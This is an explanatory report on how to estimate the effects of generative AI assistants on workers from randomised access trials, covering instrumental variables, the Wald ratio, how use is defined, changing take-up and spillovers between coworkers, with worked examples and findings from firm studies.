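# Estimating the effect of AI tool use on workers from randomised access offers when take-up is partial and coworkers spill over

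## How a trial of randomised access works

In a randomised access trial, an organisation gives a randomly chosen group of workers access to a tool, leaves them free to use or ignore it, and compares their results with those of workers who received no access. Since 2023, large firms have run such trials of generative AI assistants, which draft text or suggest answers while a person works. These trials are hard to interpret because some workers with access never use the tool, and a worker's results may depend partly on whether a coworker uses it.

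The standard method for handling partial take-up is instrumental variables. It estimates the effect of use from the effect of the random offer, which the trial measures directly. The textbook version assumes that workers do not affect one another. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Vazquez-Bare, 2021) drops that assumption for people in pairs, such as spouses or roommates, and shows which effects the method can still recover.

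### Why firms randomise access

Trials randomise access to an AI tool rather than its use because a firm can control who has a licence. It has much less control over whether workers consult the tool before answering a customer, and ordering them to do so may produce only token use. Most firms are also deciding whether to pay for access and then let staff use the tool as they choose.

A lottery can be a convenient way to allocate access when licences are scarce. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, when each company could buy at most 300 licences. Each of the 66 firms in the experiment agreed to allocate at least 50 of its licences at random. Half of the 7,137 workers received access, and the firms did not require them to use it for particular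 tasks. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which describes a Copilot experiment of this design, reports that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because participants had only an even chance of a licence.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a four-week trial among customer service agents in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents gained access to an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the suggested text with one click, edit it first, or ignore it. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used a suggestion and 6.2% used one in every chat. Copilot use also varied widely. Of the workers with access, 10% never used it, 1.6% used it every week, and the median worker used it in 39% of weeks.

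Comparing people who used the tool with people who did not does not isolate the tool's effect, because the two groups differed before the tool arrived. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that motivated workers were more likely to adopt generative AI, and that working ten extra hours a week was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of adoption. Ability also matters. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, linked a survey of about 18,000 Danish workers to official earnings records. Within an occupation, workers who used ChatGPT had earned slightly more before its release, although they were younger and less experienced. If eager and able workers adopt first, users will outperform non-users even if the tool has no effect.

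The bias can also run the other way. At Alibaba, agents who had lower customer ratings and slower chats before the trial used the assistant more, so comparing users with non-users would make the tool look worse than it was. Comparing chats instead of agents would not solve the problem, because the chats with AI help differed from the rest. Ni and colleagues found that agents used the assistant more when a customer was making contact for the first time, and less when they were handling several chats at once.

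An analyst can adjust for whatever the firm has recorded, such as tenure or past ratings. This removes the bias only if, among workers with the same records, use is unrelated to how well they would have done without the tool. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, point out that randomisation does not support that assumption, since workers were randomly assigned the offer but chose whether to use the tool.

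### Offers, use and outcomes

The method needs three variables for each worker. The offer, Z, equals 1 if the lottery gave the worker access and 0 otherwise. Use, D, equals 1 if the worker used the assistant, by some stated definition, and 0 otherwise. The outcome, Y, is whatever the firm wants to improve.

We define causal effects using potential outcomes, the results that the same worker would have under different conditions. Leaving coworkers aside for now, each worker has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they use the tool and Y(0) if they don't. The effect of using the tool on that worker is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because in any given week the worker either uses the tool or doesn't, so a trial can at best estimate averages of it across workers.

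Use has potential values too. D(1) is whether the worker would use the tool with an offer, and D(0) is whether the worker would use it without one. In many trials of new software, workers can decline the tool but cannot get it without an offer, so D(0) = 0 for everyone. This is called one-sided noncompliance. Every worker is then either a complier, who uses the tool only if offered it, or a never-taker, who does not use it either way. The firm can tell them apart in the group with offers by looking at who used the tool, but not in the group without offers, where nobody uses it. It therefore cannot pick out the compliers in both groups and compare them directly.

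It can compare the two groups whole. The intention-to-treat (ITT) comparison is the average outcome of workers with an offer minus the average outcome of workers without one, whatever use followed:

ITT = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Here E[Y | Z = 1] is the average of Y among workers with Z = 1. Because a lottery formed the groups, they contain eager and reluctant workers in the same proportions, apart from chance. The ITT comparison therefore gives the effect of the offer without any assumption about why people use the tool.

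The effect of an offer depends on take-up, which can change, so an estimate of it may not be enough even for a firm that plans to buy licences and leave use voluntary. Weekly Copilot use peaked at 55% of the workers with access and settled at about 37% in the last two months, while average daily use at Alibaba rose over the four weeks. Athey and Imbens raise the same problem with drug trials, where patients who know that the drug is unproven may be more likely to stop taking it than later patients. The effect of use itself may generalise better to other settings, though they add that no formal result guarantees this.

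### From the offer to use: the Wald ratio

In an invented example, agents at a support desk resolve an average of 20.0 tickets a week without an AI assistant. A lottery offers some agents access, and half of those offered it use it. All the agents offered access, including those who don't use it, average 21.5 tickets, so the intention-to-treat (ITT) difference is 1.5 tickets. Since only half of these agents did anything differently, the average gain among that half must have been 3 tickets.

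The general argument takes a few lines. Write c for the share of compliers, so that never-takers make up 1 − c. Under one-sided noncompliance, the average outcomes in the two groups are

E[Y | Z = 1] = c × E[Y(1) | complier] + (1 − c) × E[Y(0) | never-taker]

E[Y | Z = 0] = c × E[Y(0) | complier] + (1 − c) × E[Y(0) | never-taker]

The never-taker terms are identical, and subtraction removes them:

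ITT = c × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]

The share c is visible in the data, because it is the share of workers with an offer who use the tool. Dividing by it gives the Wald ratio:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier] = ITT / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

With one-sided noncompliance the second term in the denominator is zero. At the support desk the ratio is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3.

The subtraction relies on randomisation and on an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Randomisation makes c, and the average outcomes of each kind of worker, the same in both groups. Under the exclusion restriction, an offer changes a worker's outcome only by changing their use of the tool. If never-takers worked faster because they felt flattered by the offer, or slower because a new panel cluttered their screen, their terms would no longer cancel, and the ratio would wrongly include the change in their outcomes in the effect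 on compliers. Randomisation does not rule this out. Ni and colleagues looked for such an effect among the Alibaba agents who had access but never used a suggestion, and found no significant change in their main outcomes.

The offer must also change use, or the denominator of the estimate is zero. This change is nearly guaranteed in these trials, because workers can't use the tool without access. Weaker prompts may not change use. Humlum and Vestergaard told a random subset of their Danish respondents how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. This shifted their beliefs but not their use over the next two weeks, so a random message of that kind could not serve as an instrument for use.

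Athey and Imbens list several early, independent versions of the result, including a 1984 article by Bloom, and some of these cover only one-sided noncompliance. Imbens and Angrist (1994) gave the general result and called the quantity the local average treatment effect, the average effect on people whose treatment status the instrument changes. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, restated the method in terms of potential outcomes and defined the types of people, including compliers and never-takers, needed to interpret it. The usual illustration is an earlier study by Angrist of the American draft lottery, in which a random number decided whether a man was eligible for military service, though many men served or stayed out regardless. *Labour by Design* (2022) explains that the ratio in that case gives the effect of service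 on the earnings of men who served because of their number.

In an AI trial, the Wald ratio gives the average effect on compliers. With one-sided noncompliance, every user is a complier, so this is the average effect on the people who chose to use the tool. The ratio doesn't measure the effect on never-takers, because they are never observed using it. A firm considering making the tool compulsory would need to know that effect, and could infer it from the ratio only by assuming that never-takers resemble compliers.

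The support desk example also shows how far wrong comparisons by use can go. Suppose half of the agents receive an offer and the compliers are the stronger agents. Without the tool, compliers resolve 22 tickets a week and never-takers resolve 18, so the overall average is still 20. Using the tool raises the compliers to 25. Now suppose instead that, without the tool, compliers resolve 18 and never-takers resolve 22. The true effect of use is 3 tickets a week in both cases.

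| Comparison | Result if stronger agents adopt | Result if weaker agents adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Users against non-users, among agents with an offer | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Users against all non-users in the trial | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Users against all agents without an offer | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Wald ratio | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The error in each of the first three rows is the baseline gap between compliers and never-takers, here 4 tickets, multiplied by the share of never-takers in the comparison group. Never-takers make up all of the non-users among agents with an offer, two thirds of the non-users in the whole trial, and half of the agents without an offer. The third comparison is still off by 2 tickets in either direction, even though excluding the agents who declined the tool looks reasonable.

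Published trials report the effect of access and the effect of use side by side. At Alibaba, access raised customer ratings by an estimated 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and use raised them by 0.184 points. Use was measured as the share of an agent's chats in which the agent sent an AI suggestion, edited or not, so the 0.184 points is the estimated effect of going from none of the chats to all of them. Dillon and colleagues found that access to Copilot cut time on email by 1.3 hours a week and that regular use, defined as use in at least half of the weeks, cut it by 3.6 hours. Both pairs of estimates come from regressions that also adjust for each worker's record before the trial, but the effect of use is still essentially the effect of access divided by the increase in use that access caused.

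### When workers affect each other

Everything so far assumes that an agent's tickets depend only on that agent's own use of the tool. Imbens and Rubin, in *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models*, include this condition among the assumptions behind the ratio, as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. It may hold where people work alone. Ni and colleagues state that Alibaba's agents worked independently, with 84% of the company's official customer service agents fully remote, and that one agent's performance did not directly affect another's. The assumption is much less plausible for two people who share a queue or answer each other's questions.

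Vazquez-Bare's framework begins with the smallest case, in which every worker has one partner. Partners may affect each other, but pairs do not affect other pairs. A worker's potential outcome now depends on both partners' use of the tool, written Y(own use, partner's use). Each worker has four potential outcomes: Y(0,0) if neither uses the tool, Y(1,0) if only the worker does, Y(0,1) if only the partner does, and Y(1,1) if both do. The exclusion restriction now requires that the two workers' offers affect the outcome only through whether each of them uses the tool.

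The direct effect is the change in a worker's outcome caused by the worker's own use, with the partner's use held fixed. It is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) when the partner does not use the tool and Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) when the partner does. The spillover effect is the change caused by the partner's use, with the worker's own use held fixed. It is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) when the worker does not use the tool and Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) when the worker does. The two versions of each effect can differ. For example, an agent who picks up good answers from a partner's AI-assisted replies may gain less from them once the agent uses the assistant too.

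A worker's use of the assistant may also depend on both offers, so potential use becomes D(own offer, partner's offer). For example, a worker might not use the assistant when only they have access, but use it when their partner has access too.

In the support desk example, agents now work in fixed pairs. The lottery can give an offer to neither agent, one or both, so each agent falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the agent and their partner receive offers. A pair with one offer puts one agent in the (1,0) cell and the other in the (0,1) cell. The outcome is again tickets resolved per week.

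| Own offer, partner's offer | Share of agents using the tool | Share of their partners using it | Mean tickets per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0% | 0% | 20.0 |
| (1,0) | 50% | 0% | 21.5 |
| (0,1) | 0% | 50% | 20.5 |
| (1,1) | 60% | 60% | 22.4 |

The first two rows are the numbers from the single-agent calculation, which in effect compared agents whose partners had no offer. The example assumes that an agent's own use of the assistant adds 3 tickets a week and the partner's use adds 1, whether or not the other also uses it. In the (0,1) cell, half of the partners use the assistant, so the mean rises by 0.5 × 1 to 20.5. In the (1,1) cell, use is 60%, higher than in the (1,0) cell, because a tenth of the agents take up the assistant only when both members of the pair have an offer. The mean there is 20 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 22.4.

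The manager of a real support desk would have the table but not the rule that produced it. In this example, we know that the direct effect is 3 and the spillover effect is 1, so we can judge any method of analysis by whether it recovers those values.

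## What counts as using an AI assistant

The method so far treats use as yes or no, but software logs record degrees of use, such as the number of weeks in which a worker opened the assistant or the number of queries they sent. An analyst has to decide how much use makes a worker a user. That decision can more than double the estimated effect of use, even though the offers and outcomes stay the same.

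### Possible definitions

The loosest definition counts everyone who holds a licence as a user. If every worker with an offer receives a licence and nobody else does, D equals Z, the denominator of the Wald ratio is 1, and the ratio equals the ITT comparison. This estimate helps a firm decide whether to buy licences, but it is the effect of access, even if it is labelled the effect of use.

An analyst could instead count anyone who used the assistant at least once during the trial. A worker who tries it once in the first week then counts as a user, and the share of users can only grow as the trial gets longer. Dillon and colleagues note that the ratio for any use is very close to the ITT comparison in the Copilot trial, where 90% of the workers with access used the assistant at least once.

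Some analysts require regular use to exclude casual experiments, but their thresholds differ. The cut-off in the Copilot trial was half of the weeks, while *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* gives results for workers who used the tool at least once a week. In *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) set out to interview people who had used Copilot at least a few times a week for two months or more, but three of their ten participants reported only weekly or monthly use.

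The last option replaces the yes-or-no variable with the share of tasks that a worker does with the tool, as Ni and colleagues did at Alibaba. They counted only suggestions that agents sent, so an agent who read the suggested diagnosis, agreed with it and typed a fresh reply counted as not using the assistant in that chat. The average share also depends on whether it is taken across agents' working days (28.7%) or across chats (21.5%).

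### What a high threshold does

Suppose a firm offers an assistant to randomly chosen office workers and measures the hours each worker saves per week. Of the workers with an offer, 40% become regular users and save 2 hours on average, 50% become light users and save 0.4 hours, and 10% never use it. Nobody without an offer uses it. Then

ITT = 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.0 hour

If D means regular use, the Wald ratio is 1.0 / 0.4 = 2.5 hours, although regular users save only 2.0 hours. If D means any use, the ratio is 1.0 / 0.9 = 1.11 hours, which is the true average saving over all users.

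The error has a simple form. Write r for the share of regular users among workers with an offer and l for the share of light users. Dividing the ITT by r gives

ITT / r = (effect on regular users) + l × (effect on light users) / r

The second term is the light users' total effect divided by the share of regular users, here 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 hours. A stricter threshold inflates the estimate further, because the ITT stays at 1.0 hour while the denominator shrinks. The last row of the table shows a threshold that only half of the regular users pass, assuming both halves save 2 hours.

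| Definition of use | Share of workers with an offer who count as users | Wald ratio (hours) | True average saving among them (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a licence | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Any use | 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Regular use | 40% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Heavy use | 20% | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The high thresholds fail because they break the exclusion restriction, which requires offers to affect outcomes only through D. When D means regular use, a light user has D = 0 with or without an offer, yet the offer saves that worker 0.4 hours. Randomising the offers cannot prevent this, because the problem comes from how the analyst defines D.

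Econometricians call this coarsening or binarising a treatment. In *Coarsening Bias*, Marshall (2016) distinguishes two versions of the exclusion restriction. The weak version requires the instrument to affect the outcome only by changing the amount of treatment, while the strong version requires it to do so only by moving people across the chosen threshold. An offer of an AI assistant may satisfy the weak version but fail the strong one.

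Marshall's example is a 1947 British reform that raised the school leaving age from 14 to 15. Using the reform as an instrument for years of schooling, he estimates that each extra year of late high school made a person 11 percentage points more likely to vote Conservative later in life. When he replaces years of schooling with a yes-or-no variable for completing high school, the estimate rises to 46 points. Many pupils stayed in school longer because of the reform but still did not complete high school, and the second calculation attributes the change in their votes to those who did. Marshall concludes that this coarsening inflated the estimate threefold.

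Andresen and Huber (2021), in *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments*, derive the formula for the general case, in which people without an offer may also use the tool. The extra term then covers everyone whose use changes without crossing the threshold, and it has the same sign as the average effect on those people. If light users gain, the ratio overstates the gain to regular users. If light users instead lose 0.4 hours a week while they learn the tool, the ITT in the example falls to 0.6 hours and the ratio to 1.5, which understates the gain to regular users.

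Andresen and Huber also propose a test. For each possible threshold, the analyst computes how much offers raise the share of workers at or above it. If everyone whose use changed crossed the chosen threshold, this increase must be largest there. In the example, the increase is 90 percentage points for any use and 40 for regular use, so regular use fails. When nobody without an offer uses the tool, a higher threshold fails if there are any light users. The test cannot show whether light use affects the outcome, and Andresen and Huber know of no test that can.

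Counting "any use" as treatment avoids the problem under one-sided noncompliance, where workers without an offer cannot use the tool. *On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) shows that this measure works if offers move people only from no use to some use, which is always true when noncompliance is one-sided. The ratio then gives every user equal weight, from the person who tried the assistant once to the person who relies on it daily.

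The trial does not give the effect on each group separately. It shows how light and regular users perform with the tool, but nobody can identify their counterparts among the workers without an offer. In the example, the manager knows only that 0.4 times the effect on regular users plus 0.5 times the effect on light users equals 1.0 hour. Rose and Shem-Tov explain that further assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects. If light users lose no time on average and gain no more than regular users, the effect on regular users lies between 1.11 and 2.5 hours.

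The assumption that light users gain no more is open to doubt, since people may use a tool lightly for reasons unrelated to its value. One of Sahni and Chilton's interviewees said that some colleagues mistook Copilot's limit on conversation length for a limit on their total number of tries, and barely used it for fear of running out.

Marshall prefers to fix this by putting the amount of use in the denominator. Suppose regular users do 50% of their tasks with the assistant and light users do 10%. The average share among workers with an offer is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, so the ratio is 1.0 / 0.25 = 4.0 hours saved by going from using the assistant for no tasks to using it for all of them. This figure fits both groups because savings in this example rise in proportion to use.

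If regular users needed the assistant for 80% of their tasks to save the same 2 hours, the ratio would be 2.7, a weighted average of 2.5 for regular users and 4.0 for light users that describes neither group. When effects are far from proportional to use, Marshall suggests that the ITT comparison may be more informative.

### Light use by a partner

The same problem affects spillover estimates. Suppose the office workers sit in pairs and only the partner has an offer. A partner saves the worker 0.5 hours a week by becoming a regular user and 0.2 by becoming a light user. The partner's offer then saves the worker 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 hours on average. Dividing by the 40% of partners who are regular users gives a spillover effect of 0.75 hours, but the true effect of regular use is 0.5. Dividing by the 90% who use the tool at all gives 0.33, the correct average across regular and light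 users. Light use may matter more for spillovers than for direct effects, because a partner who uses the assistant once to write a good template can share it with a colleague who uses it for months.

The "any use" definition gives less protection when both workers have offers. Suppose an analyst compares workers with access whose partners also have access to those whose partners do not. The partner's offer may turn a light user into a regular one, for example because the two start exchanging prompts. D equals 1 for both light and regular users, so the analyst would credit the resulting gain to the partner's use when part of it came from the worker's own heavier use. Rose and Shem-Tov's condition fails here because the partner's offer has moved the worker from some use to more.

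### Counted use and real use

Logs count actions that workers can perform without getting any help from the tool. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 non-production employees access to an internal AI assistant in March 2025. In the first month, 14.8% tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them about 2% of monthly pay for repeated failures. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant.

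Much of this use was padding. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged in the last working days of each month. The researchers had the text of every query and classed 31% as low quality, meaning they either duplicated one of the employee's own earlier queries that month or were unrelated to work. A language model judged relevance to work, and its labels agreed closely with human readers' labels on a sample of 1,000 queries.

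In July, after complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding and others treated it as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched at once, 8 switched later, and 15 kept the old target through December. Gong and colleagues compared employees in branches that had and had not switched, before and after each change. The lower target cut use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Low-quality queries made up about 90% of that fall, and the change in other queries was small and statistically insignificant. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

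The branches were not randomly assigned to switch, and the sales figures cover only eight of them. However, sales in the two groups followed similar trends beforehand, and the result held when any one branch was dropped. A target also differs from an offer, and the study cannot show the effect of introducing the original target because every branch received it at once.

Still, the results show that a query count can be a poor measure of use. Dividing the 7% rise in sales by the fall of 28.7 queries would suggest that each query *reduces* sales by about 0.24%. More plausibly, employees had been padding their query counts in time they could have spent selling. Gong and colleagues could not distinguish that explanation from others, such as a shift towards more useful queries.

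Padding would distort a randomised trial too. Suppose the firm in the office example required a minimum number of queries, and the 10% who never used the assistant submitted junk queries to meet it. The share of workers with any use would rise to 100%, and the ratio would fall from 1.11 hours to 1.0, or lower if the junk took time to write. The ratio would still be a correct average for everyone who submitted queries, but it would understate the gain to people who used the assistant for their work.

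Logs can also miss use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers at one company, initially dated adoption from the usage logs of two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. Of the 113 developers with no adoption in the logs, 36 had submitted at least one code change labelled as AI-created. Of the 451 recorded adopters, 87 had submitted one before their first month in the logs. Correcting both errors raised the estimated effect of adoption on output from 0.354 to 0.410 on a logarithmic scale, because the comparison group had included users the logs missed.

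In a randomised trial, missed use instead inflates the estimate, because the denominator depends on the logs but the ITT comparison does not. If the logs in the office example recorded only 60% of workers with an offer as users, instead of the true 90%, the ratio for any use would rise from 1.11 hours to 1.67.

### Use that grows or fades

A trial usually makes one random offer at the start, but use changes from month to month. Analysts often compute a separate Wald ratio for each period, counting anyone who has started by then as a user. Ferman and Tecchio (2023) show in *Dynamic LATEs with a Static Instrument* that these ratios mix effects on people who have been using the treatment for different lengths of time. If people without an offer start later, some effects can enter the ratio with a negative weight.

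For example, suppose 30% of workers with an offer start using the assistant in month one and another 20% start in month two. Each saves 1 hour a week in their first month of use and 3 hours a week in their second. In month one, the ratio of the ITT to take-up is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 hour. In month two, the ITT is 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.1 hours and the ratio is 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2 hours. The ratio therefore rises by 1.2 hours, which understates the 2-hour increase in the early starters' savings as they learn.

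The analyst can correct this by measuring use from the date each worker started. If a first month of use has the same effect on late starters as it had on early ones, the analyst can subtract the late starters' 0.2 hours from 1.1 hours and divide by the 30% who started early, which gives the correct 3 hours. That assumption needs checking in an AI trial, because late starters may be more reluctant users and the vendor may have replaced the underlying model in the meantime.

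*Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure* (Angrist, Ferman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a trial that assigned 5,179 heart patients to either medication or an invasive strategy centred on a procedure to restore blood flow. Some patients assigned to the invasive strategy never had the procedure, and the share of the medication group who had it grew from 12% in the first year to 29% in the fifth. The ITT difference in a quality-of-life score shrank to about two points over five years. When the researchers measured treatment by the years since each patient's procedure, the estimated benefit stayed at around four points. In an AI trial, the ITT difference could likewise shrink because the gap in use between the two groups has narrowed, even if the benefit to each user has not fallen.

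These methods assume that treatment, once begun, is permanent. That is reasonable for a heart procedure, but workers can stop using an assistant. Suppose 50% of workers with an offer start using it. By month six, 30% still use it and save 2 hours a week, while the 20% who have stopped still save 0.5 hours a week thanks to templates they made with it. The ITT is 0.7 hours. Defining D as current use gives 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 hours, which is too high because, as before, the offer has changed the outcomes of people with D = 0. Defining D as ever having started gives 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 hours, which is the correct average effect at month six for everyone who started, including those who have since stopped.

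## How one worker's AI access can affect a coworker

Offering a worker's partner access to the AI assistant can affect the worker by two routes. On the take-up route, the offer changes whether the worker uses the assistant. The worker might watch the partner use it, copy a prompt that works, or borrow the partner's account. On the outcome route, the partner's use changes the worker's results even if the worker's own use stays the same. The partner might reply faster, send more code to review, pass on errors that the worker has to correct, ask for help less often, or pull ahead in a contest for a bonus.

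The outcome route produces the spillover effect. Vazquez-Bare defines a separate effect for the take-up route, D(z,1) − D(z,0), which is the change in the worker's use when the partner receives an offer and the worker's own offer stays at z. At the support desk, the take-up route raises use from 50% to 60% among agents with an offer, and the outcome route adds 0.5 tickets a week among agents without an offer.

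If coworkers mainly affect each other's take-up, a firm might get the same result from good training as from giving a worker's partner a licence. If they affect each other's outcomes, the firm has to count the partner's gains or losses when it decides what a worker's licence is worth.

### Three pairs of workers

The likely sign of the spillover effect depends on the job and on which result the firm measures.

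When a programmer starts using a coding agent, which writes and edits code on instruction, the colleague who reviews the programmer's code will probably receive more of it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, compared early adopters at Microsoft with engineers who never used such tools. They estimated that the adopters merged 24% more pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) than they otherwise would have. If a reviewer used to spend 5 hours a week on the programmer's code and each pull request takes as long to review as before, 24% more pull requests would add 1.2 hours a week. Code that the programmer has not checked properly would take longer to review. The spillover on the reviewer's own output is therefore probably negative.

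In the other direction, a reviewer's AI access probably has a positive effect on the programmer, who waits less when the reviewer checks code faster. Vazquez-Bare's basic setup treats the two members of a pair as interchangeable. An analyst who averaged over programmers and reviewers could find a spillover near zero even though both effects were large, so it is better to estimate the two effects separately by role.

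Suppose two call agents share a queue and each handles 20 calls a week. One of them starts using an assistant and handles 23. If the queue receives only 40 calls a week, 17 are left for the other agent, so the spillover effect on calls handled is −3, which cancels the direct effect of 3. If callers are always waiting, the other agent still handles 20 and the spillover is zero. Customer ratings should improve in both cases, since customers wait less. The support desk example assumes a positive spillover of 1 ticket, which would fit a desk with a backlog where agents reuse each other's answers.

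When two salespeople compete for one bonus, giving one of them access to AI likely has a negative effect on the other. If the bonus goes to whoever sells more, anything that raises one salesperson's chance of winning lowers the coworker's chance by the same amount. The effect on the coworker's sales is less certain. The coworker may lose customers both were pursuing, or give up on the bonus, but may also work harder to keep up.

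Rivalry can also violate the exclusion restriction. A worker who hears that a rival was given access may change their effort before the rival uses the tool, or even if the rival never does. The analyst would then wrongly attribute the effect of the offer to the rival's use.

### Evidence that coworkers affect take-up

Workers learn about AI tools from each other, but some have reasons to hide how they use them. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers in several sectors for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*. Colleagues' tips helped the interviewees learn, but they also took pride in removing the signs of AI from their work, because they saw doing so as proof of their expertise. Hidden use gives coworkers less to learn from, and sales staff competing for a bonus have a further reason to hide what works.

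In a much larger study, of the Microsoft rollout, Murphy-Hill and colleagues recorded the week in which each software engineer first opened GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent run by typing commands. The study ran from January 5 to April 29, 2026. For each week, they counted how many of an engineer's coworkers had used the tool in the previous 14 days. Engineers had 54% higher odds of first use when at least a quarter of their reviewing peers had used it than when none had. For an engineer with a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week, 54% higher odds would mean about a 3% chance.

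Other coworkers' use was more strongly associated with an engineer's first use of the tool. The odds of first use were 82% higher when the engineer's direct manager used the tool, and 216% higher when more than a quarter of the engineers under the engineer's manager's manager did. These estimates adjust for the week, division, seniority, tenure, earlier coding activity and earlier use of other Copilot tools.

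They still do not show that engineers copied each other, because nobody randomised who used the agent and people who work together tend to be alike. Two engineers who enjoy new software may choose the same team and try the agent in the same month without either influencing the other. They may also share a project that suits the agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate peer influence from this kind of similarity.

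Shared managers are another possible explanation. If a senior manager urges 50 engineers to try the tool, many will start at around the same time, and each will appear to have followed the others. Adjusting for broad divisions does not remove the effect of a manager within a division. The association was strongest among engineers who shared a senior manager, rather than among those who reviewed each other's code, which is consistent with managers prompting some of the adoption.

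A randomised experiment from before generative AI gives stronger evidence that coworkers can affect take-up. In *The Role of Information and Social Interactions in Retirement Plan Decisions*, Duflo and Saez (2003) studied a large American university that held an annual staff benefits fair. They randomly chose 220 of its 330 departments. In those departments, each employee who had not joined the university's voluntary retirement savings plan had an even chance of receiving a letter that promised $20 for attending the fair. Colleagues who did not receive the letter could also attend, but without the payment.

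| Group | Employees | Attended the fair | Joined the plan within 4.5 months | Joined within 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 2,039 | 28.0% | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| No letter, but colleagues received one | 2,129 | 15.1% | 5.3% | 8.8% |
| Nobody in the department received one | 2,043 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 7.5% |

Having colleagues who received letters raised attendance at the fair by 10.2 percentage points among employees who received none. Similarity between colleagues cannot explain the difference, because the researchers chose the departments at random. They suggest that the letters reminded colleagues of the fair and made it seem important, or that people with letters invited others. The researchers also saw employees arriving in groups.

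The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The university's benefits office did not let the researchers record the names of attendees without letters, so they asked people to state their department when entering a raffle. About three quarters of the attendees without letters did so. The 15.1% and 4.9% figures assume that the rest came from the same mix of departments. If they had all come from departments without letters, the rates would have been 11% and 9%.

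The two routes can be hard to separate, as the enrolment figures show. Employees without letters joined the plan about as often as their colleagues with letters, although only about half as many attended the fair. If only attendance mattered, and it helped everyone equally, the group with letters should have gained more than twice as much. Attendees may have passed on what they learned to colleagues who stayed away, which would be the outcome route. Or people who came with colleagues may have got more from the fair than people who came for $20, or the payment may have led people to take the fair less seriously. Duflo and Saez could not tell these explanations apart. The gain among employees without letters was also small, at 1.3 percentage points on both dates, and was statistically significant only on the earlier one.

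Duflo and Saez used the term *social-interaction compliers* for people who attended the fair only because someone in their department had received a letter. In Vazquez-Bare's pairs, a social-interaction complier uses the treatment if either member has an offer. The fair was open to everyone, but many AI trials block the tool for workers without an offer. These trials have one-sided noncompliance, so they have no social-interaction compliers, but they can have *group compliers*, who use the tool only if both members have an offer. At the support desk, 50% of agents are compliers, who use the assistant whenever they have an offer, 10% are group compliers, and 40% are never-takers.

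A firm can test for group compliers by comparing tool use, among workers with offers, between those whose partners also have offers and those whose partners do not. A difference cannot come from similar people working together, because the lottery decided which partners received offers. Interpreting the difference as the share of group compliers requires assuming that a partner's offer never discourages use, which is called monotonicity. This assumption could fail if some workers hand suitable tasks to a partner with access and stop using the tool themselves. The 10-point difference would then be the share encouraged minus the share discouraged.

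### Evidence that a partner's use affects results

There is less evidence on the outcome route. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on whether exposure to AI changes how people talk to each other. In one, 97 participants used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version instructed to suggest either warm, empathetic replies or formal ones. Each participant then discussed the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. On average, each remark shared 3.00 words with the text that ChatGPT had shown that participant and 2.79 words with text from the other version, a small but statistically significant difference.

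In the other experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle by video call while an AI assistant gave recorded hints. The researchers varied whether the hints were helpful and whether the voice sounded human. After the assistant named an object, the share of the team's references to that object that used the assistant's term rose by about 6 percentage points. The increase was 15 points in teams that heard helpful hints in a human-sounding voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned.

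These experiments show that an AI tool's wording can carry over into human conversation, but they do not estimate a spillover effect as defined here. Everyone was exposed to AI, so neither experiment compares AI with no AI. In the customer service experiment, Riedl and colleagues measured the words of the person who had used ChatGPT, not any change in the interviewer. In the puzzle experiment, the whole team heard the assistant, so every coworker was exposed. Sharing more vocabulary also does not necessarily make anyone more productive.

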